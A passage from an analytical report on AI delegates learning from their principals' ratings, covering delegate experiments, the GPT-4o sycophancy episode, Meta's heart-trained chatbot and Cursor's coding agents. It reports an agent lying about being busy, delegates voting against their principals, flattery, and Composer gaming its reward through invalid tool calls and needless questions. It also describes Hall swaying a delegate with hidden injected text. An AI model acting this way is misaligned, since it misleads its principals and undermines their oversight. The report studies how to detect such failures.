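Some of the agents' behaviour would not have affected a rating of the deal. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and falsely claimed that it had been busy moving into a new place. The outing went ahead, and a person who rated only the result would not have known about her agent's false claim.

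The participants were all volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude, and they traded small items with colleagues using money the company had given them. Although 46% said they would pay for such a service, this is weak evidence of how strangers would feel about an agent that spends their own savings. The difference in prices is less open to this objection, because participants in the mixed runs were randomly assigned a model.

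### Learning from choices and from instructions

Ellis and Huang, economists at Monash University, had people make the same decisions as their agents, which is a more direct check than prices. Their 267 participants, all adults in the United States, first chose between the two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. With those choices still in view, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar cases. Their bonus could depend on an agent's choice, so they had a reason to instruct it well. They then chose from 13 new pairs themselves. These later choices served as blind votes, since participants had not seen what any agent chose and did not know that anyone would compare the answers.

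The main agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and differed only in what they knew about the person:

| What the agent had | Agreement with the person's new choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing about her | 65% |
| The instructions she wrote | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

The agent that knew nothing about the person matched their choice in 65% of cases, because people often choose alike. Giving the agent the person's 13 past choices raised this to 74%. With those choices, it matched people 99% of the time on the two easy new pairs and about 70% of the time on the other 11. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75% overall, so the language model was probably using about all the useful information in them.

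Just two choices from the harder pairs raised agreement as much as the written instructions did. Two choices from easy pairs raised it only to 68%, because nearly everyone answers those alike. A principal whose delegate will see few cases might therefore teach it a lot by deciding a couple of difficult ones herself. But the lotteries differed only in sums of money and their probabilities. Two choices would teach a delegate less about treasury votes, which differ in many more ways.

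People's instructions fell short mainly because they left things out. They averaged 239 characters, a few short sentences, while Claude's profiles averaged 1,546. So a text profile can hold nearly everything an agent could learn from a short record of choices, but how useful it is depends heavily on who writes it. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the profiles it wrote were no better than people's own (71%). When they gave GPT-5.4 Claude's profiles, it reached 74%.

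Choices had the greatest advantage over instructions for people whose preferences are hard to put into words. Many people prefer a sure payment to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger payment to a 25% chance of the smaller. The standard theory of choice under risk predicts the same preference in both pairs, because the second is the first with every probability cut to a quarter. For each such reversal in a person's early choices, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for the agent that had her instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent that had her choices.

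A Claude agent given a person's written instructions and another given her past choices made different predictions in 25% of cases. A Claude agent with both kinds of information followed the instructions in 67% of those cases, whereas one based on GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicting cases. Ellis and Huang think this fits the way the two companies train their models, but they did not test the explanation. Two delegates with the same information about a person could therefore vote differently, since a written comment might outweigh her voting record for only one of them.

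Participants also had to pick which agent should decide for them, the one given their choices or the one given their instructions. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to be at least as accurate as the other, so they picked poorly because they misjudged how accurate the agents would be.

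That result needs some caution because the two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 new pairs for the average person, so one lucky guess could decide which counted as better. Even someone who understood both agents perfectly would sometimes have picked the wrong one. More importantly, people chose before they had seen either agent decide anything. The experiment shows that people are poor at predicting which agent will represent them, but it didn't test whether they would learn to tell by watching the agents' decisions.

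The advantage of choices carries over to ratings of yes-or-no decisions only if the principal looks at both options as carefully as she would when choosing. The participants saw every prize and probability, and summary figures such as the average payment, far more than a two-line report would tell her.

### Votes on shareholder proposals

The Stanford class used decisions closer to politics than lotteries are. A week before the test, each of its thirty undergraduates voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing how their answers would be used. In class, they then talked to an AI system about how they would vote and why. Software stored what it had learned about each student in a text file and added the file to the prompt of that student's agent. The agents, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, voted on the same ten proposals and matched their students 62% of the time on average.

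Two agents got all ten right. *Training AI to Govern for Us* puts the probability of that at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents were tossing coins. That figure fits 22 agents, but for 30 it would be about 1 in 2,500. The agents were right 62% of the time, so coin-tossing is the wrong comparison. An agent with that accuracy has a 0.62¹⁰, or 0.84%, chance of getting all ten right. The chance of two or more perfect scores is about 3% among 30 such agents and about 1.5% among 22.

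That is still unusual, so some agents probably were more accurate than others. Even a moderate difference would make it more likely. If half of the 30 agents had been 72% accurate and the other half 52%, the average would still be 62%, but the chance of two or more perfect scores would rise to 11%. The difference could come from the students' views rather than their teaching methods, since someone who supports every request for more disclosure is easy to predict however she trains her agent.

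One of the two students with perfect scores noticed after about twenty questions that the agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered, so she asked it for ten quick questions that it expected her to find hard. The other told it to challenge his answers and make him defend them. Other students wrote out rules with exceptions, asked the agent what it had assumed about them, or had it write a "constitution" based on newsletters they read. The account doesn't give those students' scores, so it is impossible to tell whether hard questions and debate work better than these other methods.

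The average of 62% is also difficult to interpret. *Training AI to Govern for Us* compares it with 50%, but an agent that knew nothing about a student might have scored above 50%. In the lottery experiment, such an agent scored 65%. If the students had similar views on corporate governance, that similarity could account for much of the 62%.

The students' own consistency is unknown too. Suppose a student is unsure about a proposal and would give her usual answer 80% of the time. If she voted twice, her two votes would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. An agent that always gave her usual answer would match a single vote 80% of the time. A score of 62% could therefore mean that the agents understood the students poorly, or that the students had no settled views. Asking the students to vote again a few weeks later would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The training may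 also have changed some minds. If a student changed her position while her agent was questioning her, the agent would score lower for having learned the new one.

In a later session, the agents voted on three of the most divisive proposals and could trade votes for tokens. Students could watch but not step in. One agent voted against its student's preferences every time and gave no clear reason. Another changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. A third sold its vote on the proposal that mattered least to its student and spent the tokens on the other two. That student said this part of the exercise best matched what he wanted. If the sale meant voting against his stated view, it would count as a failure in an agreement rate. The text files recorded how students would vote, but mostly not how much they cared about each proposal.

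Andrew Hall, the political scientist who taught the class (not the Lars Hall of the choice-blindness studies), also built a delegate for himself. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, he describes working with Claude to write down his views on corporate governance and then giving the agent a deliberately hard case, a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended the vote he would have cast, for the reasons he would have given. This was only one case, and Hall knew his own answer when he judged the agent's reasoning.

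A second system imitated ISS, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals, but small changes to the wording of the instructions noticeably changed the result. If Hall adjusted the wording while testing on the same 35 proposals, as his description suggests, the figure would be lower on new ones. Even so, an adviser with established voting principles is probably easier to imitate than a student who has never thought about executive pay.

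Hall found both systems easy to manipulate. He got his own delegate to reverse its recommendation by adding text to a proposal, in one case text that no human reader would see. The imitation of ISS was harder to sway, but it also changed its recommendation on a proposal when he added claims that major investors supported such ideas. Feedback could make this damage worse. If a principal gives two stars to a manipulated vote, she is objecting to the result of an attack, but her delegate's software may record that she dislikes proposals of that type.

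### Voting agents in use

Event Horizon built its agents for Arbitrum DAO, which governs a blockchain network. The company compares the user to an emperor and the agent to a consul who acts on the emperor's wishes until told otherwise. According to Event Horizon's *Agentic governance*, a new user answers questions about her preferences and her tolerance for risk, and can choose from three preset characters. She can also see how her agent is going to vote, and can intervene. The service attracted over 120 agents in its first couple of weeks.

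Event Horizon's *Technical specifications* explains that all the agents share one language model and one library of documents. They differ only in their personality descriptions and lists of notes, which the software places at the start of every prompt. When a user asks her agent to remember something, it adds a note. When a new proposal appears, every agent reads it, votes automatically and explains its vote in writing.

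Among the projects here, the process Event Horizon describes is the closest to post-decision feedback. The agents report on their votes, users reply, and the replies can change later votes. Event Horizon says the purpose is to "reinforce actions that please the human voter" and to discourage votes that differ from what the voter would have chosen manually. It treats these as one aim, but pleasing voters is different from representing them.

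The team also proposed two ways to check how well an agent represents its user. It could ask her after a vote, or it could look at whether she keeps using the service, assuming that someone who lets her agent keep voting is satisfied. The second check is very weak because the agents vote by default, so a user who has forgotten she has an agent would count as satisfied.

The agents may not have been very personalized anyway. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, a proposal for further work, calls the lack of differentiation between agents one of the greatest limitations of the approach. The team found that changing the prompt makes only subtle differences and that real variety would require training the models. Users also complained that they had to be overly specific with their agents. If an agent votes much like everyone else's whatever its notes contain, correcting the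 notes will not help an unusual member much.

Users' agents vote among themselves in a separate poll rather than directly in Arbitrum's ballot, and Event Horizon then casts the whole pool's voting power for the winning option. If a user's agent votes no and most of the others vote yes, her share of that power counts towards yes. A user who looked only at the final ballot would be rating the pool's choice rather than her agent's, and might correct an agent that had voted as she wanted.

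Event Horizon's *The mission* reports about 10 to 15 voters per proposal in the service's first six months, before it had agents, and the number passed 100 soon after the agents arrived. Because the agents vote automatically, the increase mostly reflects how many people had set one up. Event Horizon argues that 1,000 agents with 95% accuracy would represent a community better than ten people who vote for themselves. The 95% figure is an example, and Event Horizon publishes no measured agreement rate.

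Relying on many agents to cancel out individual errors looks less promising at the 62% accuracy found in the Stanford class. Suppose 55% of 1,000 members favour a proposal and their agents err independently. The expected vote in favour is 0.55 × 0.62 + 0.45 × 0.38, or 51%, so on average the proposal keeps only a narrow majority. Agents that share a language model probably also share some of its errors, which would not cancel out however many agents voted.

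Developers did not always consider the person an AI delegate represented when they discussed how to judge it. In the forum thread under the *Initiative*, someone from x23.ai, which Optimism (another blockchain network) had selected to build AI delegates, suggested measuring participation, contribution and alignment with the network's mission, much as one would for a human delegate. An agent could do well on all three measures without ever voting as its principal would.

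NEAR's draft plan proposed rating agents after every proposal, but the public record up to early November 2026 shows no sign that NEAR has launched an AI delegate or that a House of Stake member has had an AI delegate's vote to rate. The NEAR Foundation scheduled its shared delegate for the first quarter of 2026 and released an early version of the proposal dashboard that the delegate would rely on. But its *Governance Public Roadmap*, which sets priorities for each quarter of 2026, lists work on human delegates' experience, execution of votes and transparency, and does not mention an AI delegate. The Block's November report on the issuance vote does not mention one either, though a short news item about tokens might well leave it out.

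Two other projects were at an earlier stage and had not yet produced results about real voters. *Need help with AI Delegate prototype*, posted by Kirill on Arbitrum's forum, outlined an agent that would announce its decision and wait a day before voting, so that the user could correct it by cancelling the vote. In February 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed that people train personal agents on their past actions to vote for them, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* reports that the bank JPMorgan is replacing outside voting advisers with an AI system for the $7 trillion it manages, but that system serves an institution and not one person.

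None of these trials or projects has reported a full test of post-decision feedback, in which real principals rate an agent's decisions, the ratings change the agent, and someone then compares its later decisions with what the principals would have chosen themselves. Other trials may exist, especially inside companies, but no published result described here shows whether a delegate agrees with its principal more or less often after its first ten ratings. Event Horizon had most of what it needed to find out. It already showed users how their agents were about to vote, and it could have asked some users for their own vote before showing them the agent's.

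## Deployed products trained on user ratings

Companies have trained chatbots and coding tools on the reactions of far more people than any trial of AI delegates has recruited. In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it made the chatbot sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025, when 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI began releasing a new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal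 cafe" and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning, using reward signals that include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the chatbot's memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

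An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can together favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a plain answer on the main signal and three points higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer gains 0.6 points on the plain one, which still scores higher overall. Another change that favours flattery by 0.6 points would also be harmless alone. With both changes, the flattering answer gains 1.2 points and scores higher than the plain one.

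The update passed OpenAI's usual checks. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. None of the checks that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy.

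Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. In both accounts, the company released the update because users had responded well to it, a decision OpenAI now describes as "the wrong call".

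OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B test looks good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned trials in which volunteers could comment on a model before launch. Three days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in training.

When the less flattering GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company that sells delegates could face the same pressure if its customers preferred agents that agreed with them.

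### How far the ratings were to blame

OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account, it more cautiously gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have played a part, and said that users' ratings, which can sometimes favour agreeable answers, "likely" amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the most definite explanation, reporting that teams inside the company identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

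To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the new signal and compare the two models, but neither of its accounts describes doing so. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version, which OpenAI then restored. If the new signal arrived only in April, it cannot have made the March version sycophantic. But OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to train its models, so ratings may have contributed to the sycophancy of both versions.

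The episode is therefore weak evidence about the cause of sycophancy but much stronger evidence that ordinary checks can miss it. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings cannot show whether a model earned them through sycophancy. If NEAR's developers released a new version of a delegate because members rated its votes more highly, their test would have the same flaw. They might also take longer to notice the problem, because a badly judged treasury vote is much harder to recognise than absurd praise for a cereal cafe.

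### A chatbot trained to earn hearts

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' reactions. OpenAI's accounts include no such comparison. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in 1,000 gets one. Meta trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a reply was to receive one.

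Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three learned from the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
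| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Training on hearts clearly produced more hearts at the higher weight. The 9.7% gain at the lower weight is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many.

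Much of the gain came from a change in manner. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a fall of 0.25 points means that trained annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss.

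The chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user had finished, because users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation. As a result, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In one high-scoring reply, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes responded to gibberish with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

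A delegate could make a similar mistake. Suppose its principal mostly leaves ratings when she hears that a project has finished, because she is pleased and has the report open. A delegate trained on those ratings might start to favour projects that finish quickly, even though she was rating the good news and did not prefer short projects.

Replies without a heart also caused problems. The team labelled them all as negative examples, so the reward model treated an ordinary correct answer like a bad one. It also penalised appropriate refusals, since people seldom give refusals a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Delegates that vote against attractive but unsound proposals would probably get few hearts too.

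Across ten earlier chatbots, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each received from real users, but the model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. A developer could likewise build a model that predicts a principal's ratings almost perfectly and still not learn whether the votes she rated were right.

Han and colleagues favor learning from users because paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' priorities. They chose hearts partly because people who left more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users whose share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But this compares different people, and someone who already likes the product will probably both leave hearts and return. Han and colleagues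 recommend using the heart model only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

In one of their side experiments, they took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the original comparisons, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. Good-or-bad ratings can therefore nearly replace comparisons when they are plentiful, but this is little help to a delegate with only a few dozen ratings.

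### Coding tools that learn from their users

Programmers give an AI tool feedback many times an hour, even without rating it. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and explains how the company trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject.

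In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher proportion of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of work, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from withholding suggestions they would have rejected, which helps people concentrate but is different from finding better suggestions.

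Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is closer to a delegate than Tab is, because it edits files and runs commands, and the programmer reacts afterwards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns those reactions into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. Each version must pass a set of standard tests before release. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

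Composer also found ways to avoid bad ratings. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue a correctly formed request, known as a tool call. The company originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so a failed task that included one carried no penalty. Composer learned to issue invalid calls when it was likely to fail. The company stopped this by counting those calls as negative examples.

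Composer also learned a subtler exploit, which was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it did not write could not lower that part. The simulated booking assistant that talked people out of their trips had avoided negative feedback in a similar way. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too often, and the proportion of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and then changed the reward. The operator of a delegate could check for the same problem by tracking how often it abstains or refers a case back to its principal.

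Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes exploits more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulated test, a model that cheats scores higher, but real users with work to do will notice the cheating, so each exploit works like a bug report. The argument assumes that users can tell when the work is bad. Programmers often can, because faulty code fails when they run it. The users who tried the GPT-4o update had no comparable test for a flattering answer, and they liked the update. A principal rating a treasury vote is usually more like those users than like a programmer.

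Whether an edit survives in the code is a better measure than immediate approval, because the programmer has had time to find its faults. GitHub tracks something similar for its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of characters that users accepted and kept by 20%. Delegates have no good equivalent, because a signed contract stays in force whether or not the principal likes it.

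Cursor's Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues think that agents will increasingly work in the background for hours, as a delegate would. Feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", since the user would judge a complete outcome. The team is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. But even now the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches, and each cycle uses billions of tokens, far more than one principal could supply.

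### Who leaves a rating

In all of these products, people choose whether to respond. If those who do aren't representative, a decision that most people dislike can have a good average rating. Suppose a delegate shared by 1,000 members votes to pay for a conference. If everyone rated the vote, 700 would give it two stars and 300 would give it five, for an average of 2.9. But the enthusiasts care more, so 20% of them leave a rating, compared with 2% of the others. The software receives 60 five-star ratings and 14 two-star ratings, and reports an average of 4.4.

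Real ratings often err in the other direction, because people are quicker to complain than to praise. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a working AI system with an estimated 34% of satisfactory responses based on user ratings, but 83% after their correction. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users were nine to ten times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. The 83% comes from an earlier filing about their own method, not from an independent check of the responses.

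*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found the same tendency in programmers' messages to Cider Chat, a coding assistant used inside Google. Among about 36,000 messages from 372 people, roughly 0.2% were extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive. People gave thumbs ratings far less often than they expressed feelings in their ordinary messages. The direction of the bias probably depends on the product and on what its buttons let people express. Meta's hearts can express only approval, and they clustered in emotional conversations and goodbyes.

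Morandi and Viswanathan try to correct the bias by sorting interactions into topics, estimating quality within each topic, and weighting the topics by how common they are among all interactions, not just the rated ones. In simulations, the plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and their best method was off by 4 to 13. But that method needed rough assumptions about how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. Without those assumptions, the methods they tried were off by 22 to 33 points.

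Different levels of satisfaction can produce identical ratings. Suppose 1,000 responses receive 20 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Users may have liked 500 responses and disliked 500, and rated 4% of each group. Or they may have liked 800 and disliked 200, and rated 2.5% of the responses they liked and 10% of those they disliked. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not distinguish these cases.

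Ratings also depend on what people have discovered by the time they give them. In *Who's in Charge?*, conversations that could disempower the user received more thumbs-up than usual. Where the harm seemed to have actually happened, thumbs-up fell below the usual rate if users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's value judgements or taken actions that did not reflect their own values, but stayed above it if they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People who regret sending a message can mark it down, but someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to complain.

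OpenAI, Meta and Cursor each used reactions from many users to train models that many people share, so their results cannot show what happens when a delegate learns from one person. Selective rating would still affect such a delegate, because its principal chooses which votes to rate.

Suppose a user likes 20 of her delegate's 30 votes, and comments on half of the votes she dislikes but only a tenth of those she likes. The delegate will receive about five complaints and two approvals. If it counts only those comments, it will conclude that she dislikes most of its votes, although she likes two-thirds of them. If it had these comment rates, it could learn from her silence as well. If she was equally likely to like or dislike a vote, the absence of a comment would raise the probability that she liked it from 50% to 64%. A company can estimate how often its users comment by studying thousands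 of them, but the delegate has only her record, and her habits may change whenever she gets busy.

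## Ways to collect and use ratings that keep them informative

A delegate that waits for comments learns mostly about the votes its principal felt strongly about. Its developers can instead choose which votes to ask her about, how to word the question, and what she sees before she answers.

### Asking about the decision

The question "Would you have voted the same way?" concerns only the decision, which is what the preference model has to predict. The answer to "Are you satisfied with this vote?" can also reflect the principal's view of the report, the result and the agent's manner.

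*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) found that satisfaction can fall even when people think their agent represented them accurately. In the study, 746 participants each helped to divide three budgets among AI safety priorities. For one budget, they joined a discussion with AI agents. For another, an agent interviewed them and joined the discussion in their place. For the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 when participants spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 with the single system. Participants also said whether the agent had represented their opinions accurately and whether it had said things they wouldn't say, but their answers explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between speaking for themselves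 and sending an agent.

Some people missed taking part, and one complained of having "no agency in the discussion". If a delegate's software treated such a person's low rating as evidence that it had misjudged her preferences, it would change a model of them that might have been right. Satisfaction also depended on how cooperative the agent was. People whose agents had been randomly made less cooperative showed a stronger preference for being represented over speaking for themselves. A delegate trained on satisfaction could therefore become more combative without learning anything about what its principal wants.

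Asking a general question about accuracy is not much more reliable. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK helped write descriptions of themselves for agents that would answer questions about household energy on their behalf. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when the people and their agents separately answered new questions, some agents agreed with their person throughout, and others hardly at all. Participants had judged their agents on examples they had already helped to correct. A principal should therefore judge one vote at a time, preferably on a kind of proposal she has not already discussed with her agent.

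The wording of the question can change the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) argues that developers can use interface design and other interventions to lead people to report preferences that fit a chosen formula. Lambert notes that the effects of small interface changes are not well studied. Asking separately about the decision and the report would show whether a two-star rating was for the decision or the report, though each extra question may reduce the number of people who answer. The agents in both experiments represented people, but neither experiment trained agents on answers to differently worded questions, so the advantage of asking about the decision remains an inference.

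### Blind votes

Even a well-worded question has a weakness if the principal answers it after reading a persuasive report. She may say that she would have voted the same way because the report has just convinced her. A blind vote avoids this, because she decides before she sees what the agent chose. It could work as follows:

1. The agent decides how to vote, and the software records its choice where the agent can no longer change it.
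2. The software then picks a random sample of cases, perhaps one in ten, so the agent cannot prepare differently for the cases she will check.
3. For each of these, the principal reads the proposal or a summary that her agent did not write, and votes.
4. The software compares the two votes, and hers is the one that counts.

Letting a rater's vote count gives her a reason to study the proposal. It may also make her answer more natural. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites research in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

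Suppose the agent again considers it equally likely that its principal favours grants or thrift, and her own vote reveals which she favours 95% of the time. If she votes for a grant, the agent's probability that she favours grants rises from 0.50 to

0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

Approval of a plainly reported grant vote raised the probability only to 0.73, and approval of a persuasively reported one raised it to 0.53. Reaching 0.95 would take three approvals in a row of plainly reported votes, or 25 of persuasively reported ones. But the 95% figure assumes that the principal reads the proposal carefully. If she only glances at the title and her vote reveals her aims 75% of the time, the probability rises to 0.75, hardly more than after one approval of a plainly reported vote.

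Blind votes can also show how much her ratings overstate the agent's agreement with her. Suppose she approves of 90% of the votes she rates, but the agent matches only 62% of her blind votes on a similar set of cases. She must then be approving of at least 28 votes in every 100 that she would not have cast. The reports on some of those votes may have taught her something, as a report on page nine of the workshop budget would have. The comparison shows how much her judgement changes after she reads the reports, but someone still has to check whether they were accurate.

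Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment and the Stanford class in *Training AI to Govern for Us* both scored agents by blind vote, but neither then trained the agents on ratings and retested them.

### How many blind votes a check needs

A few blind votes can teach an agent a lot, but measuring how well it represents someone takes many more. If the agent agrees with its principal on a share p of n randomly chosen cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

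1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 62% agreement, the average in the Stanford class, the margins are:

| Blind votes | Margin either way |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points |
| 29 | 18 points |
| 90 | 10 points |
| 360 | 5 points |

With ten votes, the agent's true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 92%. Even if a House of Stake member cast a blind vote on every proposal, up to 29 in all, she could not tell whether an agent that agreed with her 62% of the time was better than a coin toss. Ten votes can still expose a very poor delegate, because an agent that truly agreed with her 90% of the time would match five or fewer of them only about once in 600 checks.

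Members could pool the results of their checks. If the 139 addresses that had delegated votes in House of Stake each belonged to a different person with an AI delegate, and each person cast one blind vote, the average agreement rate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The real uncertainty would be larger, because agents that share a language model may all misread the same proposal. The average would also be a poor guide to the agreement rate for a member with unusual views.

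The software should keep these votes out of training. Once a profile contains her answer to a case, the agent can match her vote on that case without understanding her any better. Keeping the answers separate also lets developers run an old and a new version of the agent on the same cases, which is the most direct way to find out whether her ratings have improved it. If the two versions vote differently on a fifth of cases, about 75 held-out votes would measure the change in agreement with her to within 10 points. Reaching the same precision with a separate sample for each version would take about 180 votes per version. Developers who keep adjusting an agent to score well on the held-out cases will gradually fit it to them, so they also need new cases from time to time.

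Votes used for training can come from different cases than votes used for testing. In the lottery experiment, agents learned more from hard cases than from easy ones, so a principal could choose hard cases for training while the software picks test cases at random.

### Options first, argument later

Between blind votes, the principal will still rate decisions the agent has made. A fairer rating screen would describe the option the agent chose and one it rejected in the same neutral terms, in random order, and ask which she prefers before revealing which one the agent chose and why. For a contract, it could show the signed version beside the best draft the agent turned down.

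Fell's interviews suggest why the order matters. One participant supported making a discounted energy tariff depend on the time of use, partly because it might stop people from watching television all day. The agent's answer focused on how hard it would be for some households to shift their use. After reading it, the participant agreed and said the agent had "very cleverly captured everything that I would want". If the software had recorded only that comment, it would have counted a disagreement as a success. Fell did not compare people who read the agent's reasons with people who didn't, so the study cannot show how often the reasons themselves changed someone's mind.

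A principal who rates a vote without seeing the delegate's argument may mark down a good one, as in the workshop example, where the agent had read page nine and its principal had not. The software could ask for her preference twice, before and after she reads the reasons, and store both answers. A change that follows a checkable fact, such as what the budget pays for, is much better evidence of her informed choice than a change that follows a compliment or a prediction. This takes more of her time than a single star rating, and the delegate's report would need to separate facts from argument for the comparison to be informative.

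### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to learn from approval even if the agent can influence the feedback. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and the feedback changes only the probability of the action it asked about. The two actions may be the same by chance, but an action that influences the feedback can no longer systematically raise its own score.

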